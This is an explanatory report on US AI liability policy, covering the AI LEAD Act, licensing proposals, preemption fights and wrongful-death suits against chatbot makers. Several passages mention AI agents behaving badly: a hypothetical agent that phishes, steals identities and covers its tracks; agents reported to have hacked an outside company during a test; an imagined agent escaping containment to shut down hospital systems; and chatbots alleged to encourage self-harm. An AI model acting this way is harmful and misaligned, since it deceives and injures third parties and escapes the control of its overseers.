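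Weil also explains why negligence may be too lenient. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability the company pays in either case, so it has to consider for itself whether to build the system.

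The case for liability is strongest for people who have no dealings with the company. Unhappy users can put pressure on a company by switching to another chatbot, but strangers harmed by its AI system can't. Weil imagines a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current Rhode Island law, he writes, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented this, and there may not be one.

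Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. It would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. The AI LEAD Act would help these victims less, because they would normally have to identify a safer design or rely on the strict liability claim, which the act does not define.

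Durbin's bill would meet only some of Frazier's objections. It would set a national minimum, but states could add stronger rules, and judges would get no more technical training. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (December 2025), Frazier urged Congress to take the lead on AI. A federal liability law would be one way to do so, though he was responding to an executive order, not to this bill.

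The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to singling out AI. Its paper *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) appeared eleven days before the bill and criticized Colorado's AI law and New York City's audit rule for hiring software. It argued that a job candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. It also argued that special rules for algorithms would discourage employers from using software that might be fairer than their managers, and would favor big companies, which can afford lawyers and insurance.

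The complaint about audits does not apply to Durbin's bill, which requires none, but the complaint about unequal treatment partly does. If a screening program wrongly rejected a job applicant, the applicant could sue its developer for lost income, and under strict liability would not have to prove carelessness. If a careless manager made the same mistake, the applicant would usually have no claim without proof of discrimination. Ordinary product liability law also seldom covers purely financial losses, so in this respect the bill is stricter on AI than existing law is on other products. AEI's faulty spreadsheet might well count as AI under the bill's definition.

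Law professors have published little about the bill itself. *AI as a Product*, from the law library at the University of Illinois Chicago, does discuss it and is broadly favorable. It warns that causation is hard to prove because even developers often cannot explain how a model reached a decision. It adds that a chatbot may be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data, and that many parties can share responsibility, including suppliers of training data. The bill has rules for developers and deployers, but a company that only sold contaminated data would probably be neither.

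### Liability compared with licensing

Under licensing, a company would need a public authority's approval before building or releasing an AI system. Hawley has supported both licensing and lawsuits since 2023, when he and Richard Blumenthal proposed a "licensing regime administered by an independent oversight body" with the power to audit companies.

Reason's *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?* rejected that plan and recommended tort law, including product liability, instead. It cited estimates that the tort system cost $443 billion in 2020, while federal regulation cost about $1.9 trillion a year. These totals cover the whole economy and leave out the benefits, so they provide little evidence about AI. Reason's later attacks on the AI LEAD Act may be consistent with this position, because in 2023 it praised rules that courts develop case by case.

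Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the same day that Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers of advanced AI could not deploy a system until it met criteria set by a new federal program, according to PYMNTS. This would in effect be a licensing requirement. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported.

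| | AI LEAD Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Nearly all AI | Advanced AI |
| When it takes effect | After an injury | Before deployment |
| Who decides | Judges and juries | The Energy Department |
| What developers must disclose | Evidence demanded in a lawsuit | Code, training data and model weights, on request |
| Main sanction | Damages | $1 million for each day of unapproved deployment |

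Others have also wanted both lawsuits and testing before release, among them Jane Doe at the September hearing and Durbin himself in 2023.

Medicine already combines licensing and liability. A drug company needs federal approval to sell a new drug, and patients can still sue over some of the injuries it causes. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal approval for a medical device blocks most state-law claims over its safety. Under the AI LEAD Act, compliance with a safety rule would only be evidence in the developer's favor, so it would not block claims under the Act. If Congress passed both of Hawley's bills, a developer that skipped the evaluation would face the daily fine, and an injured person could argue that the breach made the system defective.

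Liability could take effect sooner than licensing, because courts already exist, whereas a licensing agency would have to hire experts and write criteria before it could approve anything. Once it was running, the agency could stop a dangerous system before anyone used it. Weil objects that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving safety afterward. Licensing is also hard to apply to chatbots, because developers change them so often that either every update would have to wait for approval or the public would soon be using a version that nobody had approved.

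The two approaches also rely on different people to discover the danger. Weil expects liability to make companies search for risks, but Ramakrishnan fears that it will discourage them, because a test that reveals a danger also creates evidence for future lawsuits. Suppose a hidden fault would do $20 million of harm and cost $12 million to fix. A company that never looks for it might escape half the damages, because some juries would decide that it could not have foreseen the fault, so it expects to pay $10 million. A company that finds the fault must spend $12 million on the repair or risk paying the full $20 million. The company therefore does better by not looking, although the repair would save $8 million overall.

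Barnes & Thornburg gave companies the opposite advice in an October 2025 alert on its website, telling them to record their tests, risk assessments and the alternative designs they considered because the records could help them defend against negligence claims. That is sensible for a company that expects its records to look good. Ramakrishnan worries about companies that don't, and he concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check that developers investigate risks properly.

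The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, proposes stricter liability in response to the same secrecy. It argues that victims cannot prove a defect when the developer keeps the evidence to itself. Its model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. The AI LEAD Act would partly address this by voiding terms in a developer's contract with a deployer that unreasonably limit liability.

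Even under strict liability, the victim must prove causation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability law already provide the basic tools for AI harms, but concedes that victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Its example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Even a detailed investigation of such a crash may not show whether the cause was poor human oversight, bad sensor programming or a wider flaw in the system.

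Liability weakens further when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. It would turn down a safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year, even though the safeguard would prevent $2 billion a year in expected harm.

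Insurers could help by charging more for dangerous systems. Gabriel Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance would probably not work without liability. A company has little reason to insure against damages it will never owe. But no insurer is likely to cover $2 trillion. A licensing authority could refuse approval even if the developer had little money, provided it recognized the danger in time. The disagreement among experts that Weil describes would make that difficult.

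Product liability is also a poor fit for a system that a company uses only internally, a limit that Ramakrishnan discusses. The AI LEAD Act applies its design test at the time of sale or distribution, and such a system may never be sold or distributed. A licensing rule would have the same gap unless it counted internal use as deployment.

Some harms have no identifiable victim. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the "liar's dividend", in which people hear so much about fakes that they stop believing authentic material. A politician can then dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. The public is worse off, but no individual voter could prove damages. State attorneys general could seek a court order under the AI LEAD Act, but they would still need to prove an injury that fits the Act's definition of harm.

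The Risk Evaluation Act covers a wider range of harms. Its list of adverse incidents includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and officials could study these without waiting for someone to sue. But it is hard to imagine a pre-release test that would show that a system was going to damage the labor market.

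## Courts, state law and rival bills in 2026

### The preemption clause

The AI LEAD Act would give people a federal right to sue, in addition to their existing rights under state law. The U.S. Senate text would set minimum federal protections. It would preempt, or override, state law "only where State law conflicts" with the bill, and states could enforce stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency".

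Californians could continue to sue under state law, which favors victims of a bad design more than Durbin's bill does. They can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The bill's negligence claim normally requires the victim to identify a safer design. A California family could still gain by adding the federal claim to its lawsuit, because it could recover its lawyers' fees and the bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under state law or the bill.

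The clause is less clear about a state law that is both stronger and different. If a state made every company that runs a chatbot strictly liable for harm the chatbot causes, a small firm using another developer's model could argue that the law conflicts with the bill, which lets a deployer that was merely careless be dismissed from the case. The state would answer that its law is a stronger protection of the kind the bill allows. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary only restates the clause, so judges would have to decide. A proposal by New Jersey legislators to impose strict liability for chatbots could raise the question. Their bill is narrower than Durbin's, covering only chatbots in one state.

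The bill's findings suggest more uniformity than the clause would provide. They state that a federal framework "will remove barriers to interstate commerce" and that unpredictable liability hurts small businesses. But a company that sells a chatbot nationwide would have to follow the federal law and every stronger state law. The bill would create some uniformity by making AI a product everywhere and giving every victim the same minimum claim, though companies have asked for a different kind. The sponsors may have written the commerce finding partly for judges, since Congress would base such a law on its power over interstate commerce.

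### The campaign for one national rule

Many Republicans and AI companies want federal law to replace state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these state laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On December 11, 2025 (National Law Review, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026), President Trump issued an executive order that called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and told officials to draft a national standard for Congress (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). The order could not itself repeal any state law. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for broad preemption, with "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies (Latham & Watkins, *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation*, 2026).

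Some Democrats have accepted limited preemption of state laws. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block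 unsafe models* (2026).

Dean Ball, who criticized the Risk Evaluation Act as a federal veto, has drafted a statute that would pause state regulation of AI but keep the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. These include most of negligence and product liability. During the pause, a state could not enforce a new testing rule for chatbots, but a family could still sue over a defective chatbot. Ball's draft would therefore preserve much of what Durbin values.

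A single word in a federal statute can determine whether lawsuits survive preemption. The medical device statute in *Riegel v. Medtronic* barred states from imposing different "requirements", and the Supreme Court held that the word included duties enforced through lawsuits. If Congress preempted state "requirements" on AI without mentioning the common law, companies would cite *Riegel* to get injury suits dismissed. The negotiators' descriptions of the Senate draft therefore aren't enough to judge how it would affect families like the Raines.

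### The chatbot suits

Courts have been hearing the kind of case that Durbin wants to make easier. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, the federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. She treated Character.AI's app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before a jury or an appeals court could consider either point.

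Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Under Durbin's bill, they could cite that technology as their alternative design.

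OpenAI responded in November that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, according to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's account of the case. Blaming misuse would be a weaker defense under the AI LEAD Act, because the bill's strict liability claim covers foreseeable misuse.

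In February 2026 a California court consolidated the Raines' case with eleven others before one judge. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits by July. The families' lawyers expected 50 or more, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years. In December families were still fighting in San Francisco over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

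Federal judge Richard Seeborg also refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he refused because the California cases would not resolve every claim. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

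State attorneys general have relied on a different theory. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI separately, mainly alleging that it told the public its products were safe when they were not. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Suing over a false promise of safety avoids some of the argument about whether software is a product. The nine courts could reach different answers, which companies cite as a reason for a national rule. Durbin's bill would let attorneys general sue in federal court under one standard but would not make them give up their state claims.

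In November four nonprofit advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, also sued five AI companies under California's unfair competition law over AI agents that had acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no damages. These groups could not bring such a case under the AI LEAD Act, which lets only individuals and attorneys general sue.

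### The social media verdicts

Two juries ruled against social media companies in 2026, before any jury had ruled on a chatbot. In California, jurors found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms to be addictive to young users, and a plaintiff known as K.G.M. won $6 million from Meta and Google's YouTube. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. Meta then reached a settlement in August. Bernard and Hendrix call it a landmark and think it may have encouraged the attorneys general to sue OpenAI.

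The California verdict matters for AI because it concerned the design of a platform rather than a particular post. A lawyer can make the same argument about a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking. But the jury found negligence under state law, so the verdict supports the view that victims can win without a new federal statute.

A single $6 million verdict gives Meta little reason to redesign anything, because the company takes in that much in less than half an hour. But lawyers use early trials to estimate what similar claims are worth. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each settled for $1 million, the companies would owe $2 billion, and a safer design might cost them less.

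Durbin questioned K.G.M.'s lawyer, Rachel Lanier, at a Senate hearing on the verdicts. She told him that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had testified for only one day because he was "very busy". "Well he may be very busy, but your day paid off," Durbin replied, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wanted to recall the social media executives to testify and asked for votes on child-safety bills before the committee held another hearing. The committee's release lists three of his bills but leaves out the AI LEAD Act. One of the three, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those responsible, and it passed the Senate in January 2026. Durbin has therefore made more progress with a bill allowing lawsuits over a specific abuse than with a general AI liability law.

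### Whether lawsuits changed the products

Durbin predicted that companies would change once they had to pay. OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products after families sued, but they were also under pressure from Congress and regulators.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, which publishes planned safeguards the same day |
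| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots |
| September 16, 2025 | The parents testify before the Senate |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls, and Durbin introduces the AI LEAD Act |
| October 28, 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |

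OpenAI's response is the better evidence for Durbin. In a blog post on August 26, the company promised to improve how ChatGPT blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government. The timing suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, influenced the company. No court had ordered it to pay anything, which fits the argument that the prospect of liability can be enough to change a company's behavior.

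Character.AI's case is weaker evidence. The company stopped open-ended chats for minors a year after Garcia sued, and one day after two senators proposed to ban such chats. It was facing lawsuits, an inquiry and a possible ban, and even the company may not know which of them led to the decision.

### Liability spreads through Congress

Marsha Blackburn included Durbin's proposal in the Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that she released on March 18, 2026. Her summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a right for officials and private parties to sue developers when their AI systems cause harm. Its wording is almost identical to that of the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary of Durbin's bill, and both list the same four kinds of claim. Roll Call also lists Durbin's bill among those Blackburn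 incorporated.

Blackburn's bill, as described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), shares with Durbin's an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, the same treatment of deployers and a ban on contract terms that waive rights. But it puts liability inside a much larger package that would also repeal Section 230, have federal officials evaluate advanced AI, and require audits of high-risk systems for political bias.

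Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that her draft preserves the common law and lets states go further in several areas. She had opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws without putting a federal law in their place. MLex (2026) reported that in June she was still describing limited preemption, though states would lose the power to regulate some subjects, including children's online safety.

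The White House came to favor liability as an alternative to new regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak and that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage. Durbin agrees with Bessent and Sacks that lawsuits can discipline companies, but he wants Congress to strengthen the right to sue and has never used liability as an argument against regulation.

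Hawley discussed AI agents at a hearing on September 30, 2026, after OpenAI agents had hacked an outside company during a test that summer. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

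Unlike Durbin's AI LEAD Act, the Hawley-Murphy bill requires recklessness, which usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. If a developer carefully tests its agent's containment but misses a weakness, and the agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, the developer has probably not been reckless. It might still be strictly liable under Durbin's bill. The newer bill is broader in other ways. It covers users who deploy an agent recklessly, whereas Durbin's makes users liable only for substantial modification or intentional misuse. Durbin's bill is also hard to apply when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, before any sale or distribution.

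Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the hearing that state negligence and product liability law might already apply to such incidents. He still wanted new legislation, because victims would otherwise face "a lot of confusing case law". He urged senators to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. He said criminal law would be harder to use because many hacking offenses require proof of intent and were written for human defendants.

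On October 7 Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It focuses on people harmed by someone else's AI agent, while Durbin's bill treats users and third parties alike. Weil considered liability most necessary for such third parties. Trahan also co-wrote the June draft that would preempt state laws for three years, so she evidently sees no contradiction between limiting state regulation and strengthening the right to sue.

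Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day. She had already called for national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development. Unlike Durbin's bill, her approach is meant to find the danger before release.

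### The end of S. 2937

The AI LEAD Act had five sponsors and was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

Durbin will not be in the Senate to revive the bill in the next Congress. He announced in April 2025 that he would not seek another term, and his current term ends on the same day as this Congress. Hawley's term runs until 2031, so he is the obvious person to revive it. He would first have to decide whether he still prefers its standards of negligence and strict liability to the recklessness standard he has since proposed with Murphy.
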